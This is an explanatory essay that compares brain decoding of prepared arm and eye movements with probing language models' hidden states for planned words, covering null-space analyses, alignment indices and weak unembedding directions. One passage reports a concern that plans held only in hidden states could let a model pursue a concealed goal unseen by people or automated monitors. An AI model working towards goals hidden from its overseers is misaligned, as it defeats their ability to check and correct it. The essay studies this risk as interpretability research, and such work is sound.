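# What brain decoding of intended movement and speech teaches about testing language models for internal plans

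## What does it mean to decode a plan from a brain or a language model?

Neural decoding uses recordings of brain activity to predict what a person or animal is seeing, doing or about to do. Neuroscientists have used it since the 1980s to study how the brain prepares and controls movement, and engineers have used it to build devices that let paralysed people move a cursor or produce words. In the past few years, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks, have applied a very similar method to large language models. They train a small classifier on a model's internal activity, find that it predicts words the model has not yet written, and often conclude that the model planned those words.

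*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the linear probe, the standard classifier used to decode language models, as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists use to read patterns in brain scans. Brain researchers have therefore already encountered many of the ways a good prediction can mislead. A pattern of activity may predict a reach because it is part of preparing the reach, because the animal is looking at the target, or because a muscle has already begun to tense.

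### The delayed-reach task

Much of the evidence on how brains prepare movements comes from one experimental design, the delayed-reach task. A monkey starts with its hand at a central spot on a screen. A target appears, but the monkey has to wait for a go signal before reaching to it. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2010), in *Cortical Preparatory Activity*, used a version in which the target jittered slightly after it appeared, and the end of the jitter was the go signal. The wait lasted from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds, but they analysed only trials with waits longer than 400 milliseconds, so that preparation had time to develop. Some targets required a fast reach and others a slow one. In another variant, virtual barriers forced the hand along a curved path. Electrodes recorded from neurons in the primary motor cortex and the neighbouring dorsal premotor cortex, two areas that help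 control movement.

The design is useful because the monkey has to wait. If it could reach at once, seeing the target, choosing a movement and commanding the muscles would all overlap within a few hundred milliseconds. During the enforced delay, the monkey has all the information it needs, but its arm is still. If a neuron fires more during the delay before leftward reaches than before rightward ones, that difference cannot be the command that moves the arm, because the arm isn't moving yet. Preparatory activity is neural activity that is specific to a coming movement and occurs before the movement starts. Execution activity is the neural activity during the movement, including what drives the muscles.

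However, the delay rules out only one rival explanation. The target stays on the screen throughout the wait, so a neuron that merely responded to its position would also distinguish left from right. Churchland and colleagues summarise the further findings that link delay activity to the movement. The activity predicts how quickly the animal will react and how its movements will vary from trial to trial, and disrupting it delays the start of the reach.

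### What a decoder does

A brain-computer interface turns recordings like these into a control signal. In an implanted system, arrays of fine electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal. Software typically counts the spikes on each electrode in successive short time windows, so the activity in each window becomes a list of numbers. Churchland and colleagues implanted two 96-electrode arrays in one of their monkeys, which would give 192 numbers per window at one count per electrode.

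A decoder is a statistical model trained to predict a behaviour, word or choice from a list of numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. To find the weights, researchers need examples with known answers, so they ask a participant to attempt movements or words prompted on a screen, and adjust the weights until the predictions match the prompts. They then test the decoder on trials not used for fitting and compare its accuracy with chance, which is one in eight when there are eight possible targets.

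For the user of a brain-computer interface, accuracy is almost all that matters, so any signal that improves it is useful. But accuracy alone is not enough to support a scientific claim about intentions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026), which examines networks that decode speech from brain recordings, warns that high accuracy does not guarantee that a network's internal patterns reflect how the brain works.

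### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model writes in tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, line breaks or other characters. The post *anticipation in llms* describes how the model estimates the probabilities of the next token, a sampling step picks one, and the chosen token joins the input before the cycle repeats. The model has no separate draft of the rest of the sentence, so any plan for it must be somewhere in the model's internal activity.

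The model is a stack of layers, and at each layer and token position it holds a vector of numbers called the hidden state. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a component that processes information within a single position from attention, which moves information between positions. In these models, a position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so the hidden state at the end of a poem's first line contains nothing copied from the second. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each hidden state (Ma and Rui, 2026, *Where's the Plan?*).

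In the last step, the model multiplies the final layer's hidden state by a fixed matrix and adds a constant vector, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary (*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, 2026). This step is the model's readout, the map from internal activity to output. Its counterpart in the brain is the pathway from motor cortex to the muscles.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from hidden states, which makes it the counterpart of a decoder. Ma and Rui's probes compute softmax(W**h** + **b**), where **h** is the hidden state at one layer and position, W and **b** are the weights to fit, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts these weights, but not the language model, to give more probability to the word the model went on to write. For Gemma-3-27B, which has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, W has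 about 1.4 billion entries, and Ma and Rui fitted each of their poetry probes to 1,000 examples. A probe with so many weights can memorise its training set, so only its accuracy on the 200 held-out examples is informative. They counted how often the right word was among the probe's five most probable answers, and how often the probe's answer at least rhymed.

A probe's score also needs to be compared with a baseline. Ma and Rui trained similar probes on ordinary text to predict tokens at increasing distances. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from overall word frequencies. So hidden states don't always let a probe predict tokens that far ahead.

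### The rhyming couplet

Most of this research uses rhyming couplets as its test case. Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". By their analysis, candidate endings such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active inside the model at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Ma and Rui use couplets of the same form. One opens with a line ending in "fright", which a model might follow with a line ending in "night". They train a probe to predict the last word of the second line from the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model writes that word.

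*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) explains why rhyme is useful for studying planning. An observer can tell from general principles where the rhyming word will fall and what it must sound like, but the tokens immediately before it don't determine which word it is. A couplet resembles the delayed-reach task in that the end of the first line sets the target, the body of the second line is the wait, and the final word is the reach. But the monkey's arm is still during the wait, whereas the model produces a token at every step. The hidden state at the line break has to supply the first word of the second line, whatever else it encodes, so the model is never only preparing at any point in the couplet.

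### Forward and backward planning

Even if the probe succeeds, whether the model has planned depends on what planning means. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines it by two conditions. Forward planning requires an internal representation of a word or concept that comes later than the next token, and this representation must cause the model to produce that word or concept. Backward planning requires the same representation to also shape the words leading up to the planned word or concept so that it fits.

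One of their test sentences begins "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. If a representation of "accountant" pushes the model towards "an", a later word has shaped an earlier one and both conditions hold. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, the model may well represent Austin as soon as it has processed the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would have written "is" anyway, so this is forward planning without backward planning. Maar and colleagues define forward planning slightly differently. They count encoding the later word as forward planning, and treat causing that word as part of what makes planning successful. The stricter definition is safer, because a probe can find that a later word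 is encoded even in a system that plans nothing.

Hanna and Ameisen show this with a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens. For example, when the model has just written 8, the probe might correctly predict that 14 will follow three steps later. But the model needs only a rule for adding two to the last number, so nothing inside it has to represent 14 until 14 is due. The probe can predict future tokens because the sequence is regular, and much ordinary text is also regular, though less strictly.

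The definition matters in practice. People and automated monitors can check a plan that a model writes out in its visible reasoning, but Hanna and Ameisen warn that a plan that exists only in hidden states could let a model work towards a concealed goal without people or monitors noticing. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in the models they analysed, which had at most 14 billion parameters, but the ability to plan grew with model size.

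### From "decodable" to "a plan", and from "present" to "used"

A claim that a decoder or probe has found a plan rests on two inferences. One is that activity which predicts the behaviour is a plan, and not something correlated with a plan. Churchland and colleagues describe how this inference fails in motor research. The endpoint of a reach, its velocity and the muscle activity behind it vary together, so a neuron that represented only the endpoint would still appear to represent velocity, and a decoder trained to predict velocity from it would do fairly well. Anything that varies with the plan and could explain the decoding without it is a confound. In the couplet, the obvious candidate is the word "fright". It is already in the text, and attention may have carried its sound to the line break, where a probe could use it to guess "night".

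Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested this inference on stories. They had four open models write 2,000 stories and labelled about 23,000 events by type (a change within a character, between characters, or in the world of the story). They then trained probes on the models' hidden states to predict the types of later events. For at least four events ahead, the probes beat a baseline based on how common each type was. Jung and colleagues also trained predictors that had no access to the hidden states and used only a separate model's numerical summary of the same text. The probes did significantly better than these predictors only for the next event.

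This tie removes the reason to believe that the models planned beyond the next event, since the probes' success there is what we would expect if stories were merely somewhat predictable. It does not show that the models lacked longer plans. A hidden state is a function of the text so far, so a good enough reader of that text could in principle match any probe, whether or not the model had a plan.

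The other inference goes from "the information is present" to "the system uses it". Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict the animal. For the best models, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the hidden state from another run to see whether the output changes. At every layer of that last position, they swapped in the hidden states from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal stayed the same. The swap covered only one position, so the model could still have used the rest of the prompt. Even so, the information the probe picked up at that position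 mostly didn't determine the animal.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) finds the same gap in the history of image-recognition networks. Researchers first identified units that responded selectively to particular objects, and later found that selectivity was a poor guide to which units the task depended on. Some selective units did matter, but researchers had to intervene on the networks to show this. The motor evidence is limited in a similar way. When disrupting brain activity delays a reach, we learn that the brain was using that activity, but not whether the activity specified where the hand would go.

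### Where the analogy is weak

Language models are in several respects far easier to study than brains. Churchland and colleagues isolated 310 single neurons with individual electrodes, out of the many millions in a monkey's motor areas. A researcher can read all 333,312 hidden-state numbers in Gemma-3-27B at every token position, without noise. Interpretability researcher Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists as the field's first advantage that researchers can get the response of every artificial neuron to as many stimuli as they like. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) likewise contrasts perfect access to every computation in a model with brains that are noisy and hard to reach.

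A model's weights are also frozen while researchers study it. A monkey learns, tires and loses interest over a session, and electrodes shift in the tissue, so a decoder fitted in the morning may fit less well by the afternoon. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the model is a deterministic function. Chance enters only when a token is sampled, and researchers can control that step. They can therefore run the same couplet twice, change one hidden state in the second run, and attribute any difference in the second line to that change. A monkey never makes the same reach twice from the same brain state, so Churchland and colleagues averaged over hundreds of trials per neuron to get a clear picture, and over more than two thousand in one data set.

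These differences mostly raise the standard for claims about a model, since controls that are laborious or impossible in an animal take only a few more runs of a program. But they also make it easier to mistake chance for a real finding. A ten-token line in a 62-layer model has 620 hidden states to probe, and if a researcher tries them all and reports only the best result, that result could be due to luck.

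## How did motor neuroscience separate preparation from movement?

During the wait in a delayed-reach task, the arm stays still even though some of the active neurons are only one or two connections away from the spinal motor neurons that make the arm muscles contract.

In *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex*, Lara, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) recorded from neurons in the primary motor and dorsal premotor cortex of two monkeys, and from electrodes in their muscles. While the monkeys waited to reach, the firing of 74 of 129 neurons in one monkey and 88 of 172 in the other varied significantly with the direction of the coming reach. During the same wait, the variance in muscle activity across directions was only 0.76% of its value during the reach in one monkey and 2.8% in the other.

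### The threshold explanation

Early models treated preparatory activity as a weaker version of execution activity, too weak to make the muscles respond. On this view, the go signal amplifies a pattern that is already there. A neuron that fires most before rightward reaches should then also fire most during them, because multiplying its activity by a constant doesn't change which direction produces the most firing.

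Many neurons do not follow this rule. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another as they reached to eight targets. Most of the neurons were active during both the wait and the reach, but their tuning, or how firing rate depended on reach direction, often changed between the two. For example, a neuron might fire most for rightward reaches during preparation but most for leftward reaches during movement.

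Another possible explanation is that a gate, a set of inhibitory neurons, blocks the output until the go signal. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* (2013) acknowledges that such neurons may exist but be too rare or too small for electrodes to find easily. It also suggests that a gate might not be needed, because preparation may use only patterns of cortical activity that have no effect on the areas that receive them.

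### Activity that cancels out

Suppose that two neurons drive one muscle, and that the muscle's activity is the sum of their firing rates:

M = n1 + n2

Both neurons fire at 20 spikes per second while the arm rests, so M is 40. If the first neuron speeds up by 5 and the second slows down by 5, M is still 40. If both speed up by 5, M rises to 50. Each neuron's rate changes by 5 in both cases, but only the change (+5, −5) is silent.

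With more neurons and more muscles, the sum becomes a matrix equation:

M = WN

Here N is the list of firing rates, M is the list of muscle activities, and W holds one weight for each pairing of a neuron with a muscle. W is a linear approximation to the readout. Any change in N that W maps to zero leaves M unchanged. These changes form the null space of W, and motor researchers call its directions output-null. The directions at right angles to the null space are output-potent. In the two-neuron example, the output-null direction is (1, −1) and the output-potent direction is (1, 1). Every change in N is the sum of an output-null part and an output-potent part. For example, (+8, +2) is (+5, +5) plus (+3, −3), and only the (+5, +5) part affects the muscle, raising its activity by 10.

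The cortex has far more neurons than the arm has muscles, so a null space must exist. For example, if six independent patterns of neural activity drive three independent patterns of muscle activity, at least three neural directions have no effect on the muscles. The empirical question is whether preparatory activity stays within these directions.

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, tested this in monkeys that made straight and curved reaches after a delay. They first reduced the neural recordings to a few principal components, the weighted combinations of neurons that capture the most variation. They then used linear regression to fit W to the recorded muscle activity, using only data from the movement period, and applied the same W to neural activity from the delay. If the threshold explanation were correct, W should have predicted a weak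 version of the coming muscle activity during the delay, but it predicted almost no muscle activity.

Kaufman and colleagues also found that delay activity varied with the coming reach mostly in output-null directions, rather than output-potent ones. The fitting did not force this result, because they had fitted W without using activity from the delay. They repeated the analysis between two brain areas, with the premotor cortex as the input and the primary motor cortex in place of the muscles, and found evidence of the same arrangement.

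### How a silent pattern can set up a movement

A pattern that never affected the muscles would be no use for preparing a reach. The null-space account therefore also depends on neurons acting on one another, so that the pattern at one moment helps determine the next.

In the two-neuron example, suppose that after the go signal the connections between the neurons rotate any pattern of change by a quarter turn. The silent pattern (+5, −5) becomes (+5, +5), and the muscle's activity rises by 10. If the monkey had prepared the opposite pattern, (−5, +5), the same rotation would have produced (−5, −5) and a fall of 10. The muscle's activity is the same during both preparations, but they lead to opposite movements. In this picture, preparation puts the network in the right starting state, and the network's own dynamics then generate much of the activity that drives the movement. *When preparation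 pays off* (Churchland, 2024) similarly describes preparatory activity as the first stage in a chain of events that generates movement.

*When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models* (2024) uses simulated networks to work out when a starting state of this kind is worth preparing. Some activity patterns must be output-null at first and become output-potent later, and driving the whole movement with inputs that arrive during it must be inefficient. A simulated two-dimensional network did not prepare at all when activity along its output-null direction died out. Control theorists would call that network's output-null states poorly observable, meaning that they leave little trace in any later output.

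Preparatory activity can also cause movement if nothing discourages it. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (2021) simulated a network that had to reach a good starting state quickly but was not penalized for moving early. Its activity briefly left the null space at the start of preparation, and the simulated hand drifted. With an added penalty for premature movement, the network learned to prepare quickly without the drift.

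### Two subspaces in one population

Kaufman and colleagues' result left open whether preparatory activity shares a subspace with execution activity, much of which is also output-null. Suppose there is a third neuron whose weight in the readout is zero, and execution activity varies along both (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Only (1, 1, 0) moves the muscle. Preparatory activity along either (1, −1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) would be silent, but only (1, −1, 0) lies inside the subspace that execution uses. Most models at the time assumed that preparation and execution shared a subspace. In the cortex, each of these directions would be a mixture of many neurons rather than a single cell.

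Elsayed and colleagues compared two 300-millisecond windows to find out which arrangement the cortex uses. The preparatory window began 150 milliseconds after the target appeared, and the movement window began 50 milliseconds before the hand moved. At each moment, they subtracted each neuron's average activity across the eight reach directions, leaving only the activity specific to a direction. They computed principal components separately for the two windows. The top ten preparatory components captured much of the variance in the preparatory window but very little in the movement window, and the top ten movement components showed the reverse.

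They summarised the overlap in an alignment index:

A = Tr(DᵀCD) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₁₀)

C is the covariance matrix of the preparatory activity, which measures how the firing rates of each pair of neurons vary together. The ten columns of D are the top ten movement components. The numerator, the trace of DᵀCD, is the preparatory variance that the movement components capture. The σ terms are the ten largest singular values of C, and their sum is the most preparatory variance that any ten directions can capture. If the best ten directions capture 90 units of variance and the movement components capture 9, the index is 0.1. The index is 0 when the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. In both monkeys it was close to zero.

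This separation arises within a single population of neurons, rather than from two sets that take turns. Elsayed and colleagues compared preparation with movement and scored each neuron on how much more strongly it was tuned during one than the other. The scores had a single peak near zero, whereas two specialised groups would have produced two peaks. However, the neurons that responded alike during preparation were often not the ones that did so during movement. The similarity between two neurons' responses during preparation explained only about a tenth of the variation in their similarity during movement (R² of 0.11 and 0.09 in the two monkeys).

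### Why a low overlap needs a baseline

Random directions can produce an alignment index near zero, so a low index alone is not strong evidence of separation. Two random directions are usually closer to perpendicular in a space with many dimensions than in a plane. With 127 dimensions, one for each recorded neuron, they typically lie within about five degrees of a right angle. Ten random directions would capture on average 10/127, or about 8%, of the variance of any activity, so two unrelated sets of patterns would give an index of about 0.08.

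That calculation wrongly assumes that activity varies equally across all 127 dimensions. Neurons' firing rates tend to rise and fall together, so population activity stays within far fewer dimensions, and random directions drawn from that smaller space overlap more. If the activity were spread evenly over 20 dimensions, ten random dimensions within that space would capture half of it.

Elsayed and colleagues estimated the covariance of the neurons over the whole task and used it to draw 10,000 samples of random subspaces, favouring the directions that the population used. The index from the real recordings was significantly lower than the index from these draws, so preparatory and execution activity overlapped less than chance would predict, given the space available to both. With the cruder baseline of 8%, it would have been hard to tell a real separation from the low overlap that comes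 from having many neurons.

Elsayed and colleagues ran the same test on simulated data from four models of motor cortex, including three in which preparation avoids the output-potent directions. All four gave a higher index than the monkeys' data, which confirms that the result goes beyond the null-space finding. Preparatory activity that is perpendicular to everything the population does during movement must also be perpendicular to the part that drives the muscles, but the reverse doesn't follow. They also reanalysed Kaufman and colleagues' recordings and found the same near-perpendicular subspaces.

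Although the two subspaces are separate, activity in the preparatory subspace predicts later activity in the movement subspace. Elsayed and colleagues used a linear decoder to predict the movement subspace's state 100 milliseconds after the hand started to move, based on the preparatory subspace's state at the end of the preparatory window. The predictions accounted for 95% of the variance in one monkey and 97% in the other, and they also worked well for reach directions left out of the fitting. We would expect this if activity flows from the preparatory subspace into the movement subspace. But both states vary with the same eight targets, and when two quantities each vary smoothly around a circle, a linear map can often convert one into the other even if neither causes the other.

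Researchers often train a decoder on one period of a task and apply it to another. Elsayed and colleagues point out that this is appropriate only when the two periods share a subspace. A decoder trained on activity during execution could fail completely during the wait, even though cortical activity during the wait holds enough information to predict the reach.

### Preparation without an enforced wait

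All of this evidence comes from animals that had to hold back a movement they were ready to make. The activity during the wait might be a brake that keeps the arm still, or some other product of an artificial task. Lara and colleagues tested these possibilities by having monkeys make the same reaches in three ways:

| Kind of reach | What started it | Average reaction time in the two monkeys |
|---|---|---|
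| Cued | The target grew suddenly after a delay of up to 1,000 ms | 253 and 235 ms after the cue |
| Self-started | The monkey chose when to go, and waiting up to 1,200 ms earned more juice | 935 and 996 ms after the target appeared |
| Near-automatic | The target appeared and at once moved towards the edge of the screen, where it would vanish | 205 and 192 ms after the target appeared |

The three kinds of trial came in random order, and the monkey could tell from the colour of the central spot which kind was next. Each neuron's responses in the three conditions therefore came from the same stretch of recording, so electrode movement or fatigue could not explain differences between them. The reaches were also closely matched, with a median correlation of at least 0.96 between muscle activity in the cued condition and in each of the others.

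The near-automatic reaches had no delay, so a single neuron's firing couldn't show where preparation ended and execution began. Lara and colleagues used the separation between subspaces to distinguish the two. Using only the cued reaches, they found twelve preparatory dimensions and twelve movement dimensions. In one monkey, the preparatory dimensions captured 80% of the variance during the delay and 3% during movement, while the movement dimensions captured 85% during movement and 3% during the delay. The figures for the other monkey were similar. They then measured activity along these dimensions in the other two conditions.

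In the self-started condition, the activity grew as the monkey came closer to moving and peaked shortly before the hand moved. If the activity were a brake, it should have faded over that time. The increase also appeared to be tied to the movement rather than to the size of the target, which was growing on the screen to show the rising reward. When Lara and colleagues separated early reaches from late ones, the increase developed in much the same way in both, a few hundred milliseconds before the hand moved.

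In the near-automatic condition, where an artefact of waiting should have disappeared, Lara and colleagues found that the cortex still passed through the preparatory state, but very quickly, although an earlier experiment had suggested that it skips this state when there is no delay. Activity in the preparatory subspace rose only 33 milliseconds before activity in the movement subspace in one monkey and 42 milliseconds before it in the other. By 55 milliseconds before the hand moved, the pattern across the eight directions closely matched the pattern for cued reaches, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.91 in the two main preparatory dimensions. The preparatory activity was just as clear when the researchers kept only the faster half of the trials.

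These results are averages over many trials, because the researchers did not record enough neurons at once to follow the sequence on a single reach. Even so, they make it hard to dismiss delay activity as a by-product of waiting. They also suggest that preparation need not involve much deliberation, since it can take a few tens of milliseconds. Lara and colleagues conclude that it probably serves the mechanical purpose of setting up the network that will issue the motor commands.

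### Objections from the eyes and from regression

Lebedev (2017), in a commentary that shares the title of the paper it criticises, *Cortical activity in the null space*, contrasts Kaufman and colleagues' result with older work by the neuroscientist Apostolos Georgopoulos. Georgopoulos and his co-workers summarised motor cortex activity with a population vector. They gave each neuron an arrow pointing in the direction for which it fired most, scaled the arrow by the neuron's firing rate and added up the arrows. In a very similar delay task, the sum pointed towards the coming movement while the monkey was still waiting. The population vector is also the output of a linear map from neural activity, and it was clearly not zero during the delay.

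Part of this conflict may come from comparing different outputs. A null space is defined relative to a particular readout, so activity that leaves one readout unchanged can strongly affect another. In the two-neuron example, the change (+5, −5) leaves the muscle sum n1 + n2 unchanged but shifts the difference n1 − n2 by 10. Someone decoding direction from that difference would see a strong signal that never reached the muscle. Georgopoulos's group decoded movement direction, not muscle activity, so both results could be correct. Lebedev proposes testing this by running Kaufman and colleagues' analysis on Georgopoulos's recordings.

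Lebedev's other explanation for the conflict, that the monkeys' gaze was controlled differently, is harder to rule out. Kaufman's monkeys had to look at the centre of the screen during the delay and could look at the target only when they reached, whereas Georgopoulos's monkeys could look where they liked. Gaze direction changes the firing of neurons in both motor and premotor cortex, and the direction of attention also changes it in premotor cortex. In Kaufman's experiment, activity might therefore have moved from one subspace to another at the start of the reach because the monkeys were now free to move their eyes. Lebedev also considers the possibility that Georgopoulos's monkeys looked at the target throughout, in which case the population vector could have pointed towards it during the delay because of where they were looking.

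Lara and colleagues' experiment partly addresses this, because the target's position alone can't easily explain activity tied to the timing of self-started reaches. But a monkey about to reach probably also turns its attention, and perhaps its eyes, towards the target, and it may do so in all three conditions. Lebedev suggested a more direct control: requiring the monkey to keep its gaze fixed during both the delay and the reach, so that eye position could not differ between the two periods.

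Kaufman and colleagues interpreted the regression weights, W, as reflecting real connections from the cortex to the spinal cord. Lebedev's last objection is that regression finds correlations, and that a neuron's firing may track a muscle because both receive a common input. Some motor cortex neurons correlate with arm muscles even when researchers can find no fast connection between them. Decoders for brain-computer interfaces rely on similar correlations, and Lebedev notes that they typically fail on a very different task, such as walking backwards after training on walking forwards. A W fitted during movement might predict nothing during the delay simply because it doesn't apply there.

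This objection affects the claim that preparation is silent because W cancels it, but not the alignment index, which compares neural activity with neural activity and involves no estimate of the readout. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (2024) uses a definition of movement that is closer to the real output. In mice trained to lick in response to a stimulus, it defines each brain region's movement dimensions by their similarity to activity in the brainstem nuclei that drive licking, although this similarity is still a correlation.

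### A movement system without a null space

In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) applied the null-space test to smooth pursuit, the eye movement that follows a moving object, and got the opposite result. They recorded 146 neurons in the part of the frontal eye fields that helps control pursuit. A monkey looked at a stationary spot for 800 to 1,600 milliseconds before the target began to move. In some blocks of trials the target always moved in the same direction, so the monkey could prepare. In these blocks, many neurons gradually fired faster while the eyes were still.

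The researchers fitted a linear readout from these neurons to eye velocity, using a separate block in which the target moved in eight unpredictable directions. The readout also worked well during pursuit in the single-direction block, where it explained 85% of the variation in horizontal eye velocity. Before the target moved, the eyes were stationary, but the readout predicted that they were already moving at an average of 2.9 degrees per second, roughly in the direction of the coming pursuit.

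The main directions of preparatory and pursuit activity were 65 degrees apart on average, closer to perpendicular than to parallel but with enough overlap for preparatory activity to look like movement activity. Darlington and Lisberger traced this partial separation to two groups of neurons. In the larger group, preparatory and pursuit activity tended to rise together, and in the smaller group one tended to rise where the other fell.

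Their explanation for why the eyes stay still is that this area controls a gain. In simplified form, eye velocity is the product of two signals:

eye velocity = gain × visual motion

While the target is stationary, there is no visual motion to drive the eyes, however high the gain. To test whether preparation changes the gain, experimenters moved the target at 5 degrees per second for 50 milliseconds while the monkey was waiting, and measured the eyes' response. The response grew during the wait, as the firing rates had. It was also larger when the monkey expected a fast target, peaking at about 3.0 degrees per second, compared with 2.3 when it expected a slow one. The same target motion produced different eye movements, so something about the monkey's state of preparation had changed how strongly vision drove the eyes.

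The eye-movement responses and the neural recordings came from separate sessions with the same two monkeys, so the match between them does not directly show that the neurons set the gain. Darlington and Lisberger also acknowledge that electrical stimulation of this area makes the eyes move smoothly, which complicates their account. They suspect that stimulation forces activity through connections in a way that natural activity does not.

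Their task also differs from Kaufman and colleagues' because the monkeys learned the direction by repetition instead of seeing a cue on each trial. The researchers rotated the neurons' tuning curves to combine blocks with different directions. The result held in several control analyses, including one closer to the original method. Most plausibly, the brain has more than one way to prepare without moving. Rapid eye movements do have a gate, a group of brainstem neurons whose firing blocks the movement until it is ready. Motor cortex has short connections to the spinal motor neurons and may need patterns that cancel out more than the eye movement system does. The separation between preparing and executing an arm movement does not mean that all covert activity has its own subspace, since inner speech shares much of its subspace with attempted speech.

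### When researchers choose the readout

In a brain-computer interface, the researchers write the decoder themselves, so they don't have to estimate W and know exactly which patterns of activity move the cursor and which cannot. This removes Lebedev's objection to regression, at least for the cursor, because no hidden connection can give a pattern in the decoder's null space an immediate effect on the screen.

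In 2017, Sergey Stavisky and colleagues used a brain-computer interface, where the readout is known, to study how monkeys correct a cursor's course. While the monkeys steered the cursor through the interface, the researchers displaced it partway to the target. Motor cortex first responded in output-null directions, where activity could not affect the cursor. Activity appeared only later in the output-potent directions that produced the correction. The researchers saw a similar sequence when monkeys controlled the cursor with their arms, but there they had to estimate the readout.

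The experiment confirms that motor cortex can receive new information without immediately passing it on, even while controlling a movement. The early response to the displaced cursor was output-null and came before a specific correction, but it may only have reflected seeing the error. Researchers therefore need a separate test before calling output-null activity a plan. If they know the exact readout, they can work out what a pattern of activity cannot do at that moment, but not whether it helps determine what happens next.

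## Can a language model's plan be separated from the word it is producing now?

The null-space account of arm movements relies on the cortex having far more neurons than the arm has muscles. A language model's readout instead has more outputs than inputs. Gemma-3-27B produces about 49 token scores for every number in its final hidden state. The dimensions that Ma and Rui list give ratios of about 30 for Qwen3-32B and 16 for Llama-3.1-70B.

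An output-null change in the final hidden state must leave all of those scores unchanged. Each score adds a condition, and one independent condition for each number in the hidden state is enough to rule out every change. Kaufman and colleagues' null-space test therefore can't carry over directly to a typical language model.

There are a few exact exceptions. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax's output. Some models also subtract the hidden state's mean before the readout, so adding the same amount to every number in the hidden state changes nothing. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) removes both components before analysing the readout matrix, or unembedding. The final normalisation also divides the hidden state by its size, so doubling every number has almost no effect. But these exceptions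 cover only a few dimensions out of thousands, which leaves little room for a plan.

### Directions the readout barely amplifies

The directions that the readout amplifies least could substitute for the null space. Singular value decomposition finds them by splitting the space of hidden states into perpendicular directions and giving each a singular value, which measures how much a step in that direction changes the scores. GPT-2's readout maps 768 numbers to 50,257 scores. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that the readout's singular values drop almost to zero from about the 755th onwards, so roughly a dozen directions barely change the scores.

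Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in Meta's LLaMa 2 models and called activity along them "dark". The motivation was that a model might keep long-range information along these directions, where it wouldn't interfere with next-token prediction. The directions would then have been a close counterpart of a preparatory subspace.

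Cancedda found that dark signals mainly help attention heads dispose of surplus attention. A head has to spread a fixed total of attention over the available positions, even when none of them is relevant, and heads often put the surplus on the first token. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early layer writes a large dark vector at that token, which lets it absorb attention with little effect on the word scores. To check whether this was the main role of dark signals, Cancedda exchanged them between unrelated texts at matching positions. The exchange left the first token's hidden state intact, because that state is the same in every text, but it would have removed a plan for one particular text. It did not cause the marked damage to predictions that deleting the dark signals had caused. However, the test measured average prediction loss on 405 ordinary text samples, which would barely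 rise if the lost plan mattered for only a few words.

Dark directions can also affect the model's output. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that write almost entirely into GPT-2's weakest directions. Their activity makes the hidden state longer, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else in it and the word scores move closer together. The model becomes less confident, but its ranking of the words hardly changes. The same neurons have almost no effect in versions of GPT-2 that work without this normalisation, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025).

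Even with the normalisation held fixed, a weak direction can decide which word comes next. Suppose that a hidden state has two numbers, a and b, and the readout gives three words these scores:

night = a + 0.1b
light = a − 0.1b
table = −2a

At a = 3 and b = 0, "night" and "light" both score 3 and "table" scores −6. Raising a by 1 changes all three scores but leaves "night" and "light" tied. Raising b by 1 moves the scores about 17 times less in total distance, but it puts "night" ahead.

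Xu found the same effect in ten models with up to 8 billion parameters. Replacing the weakest 5% of the final hidden state with its average moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average changed the predicted probabilities several times more. The weakest directions hold a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates. However, the total change in prediction was larger than with the random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model.

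This is a problem for methods that treat a weak direction as separate from the next word. To detect false statements by models, *HARP* (2025) splits the hidden state into a "semantic" part that determines the next token and a "reasoning" part that is supposed to have minimal influence on it. When Xu removed the reasoning part in Llama-3.1-8B, the top token changed more often than after random removals of equal length.

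### Two routes out of a position

A more basic reason not to look for a plan in the final hidden state is that later positions never use it. Attention at each layer uses what the layer below produced at earlier positions, and only the readout comes after the last layer. Unlike a silent pattern in motor cortex, a pattern in the final hidden state that doesn't affect the readout therefore can't affect any later computation.

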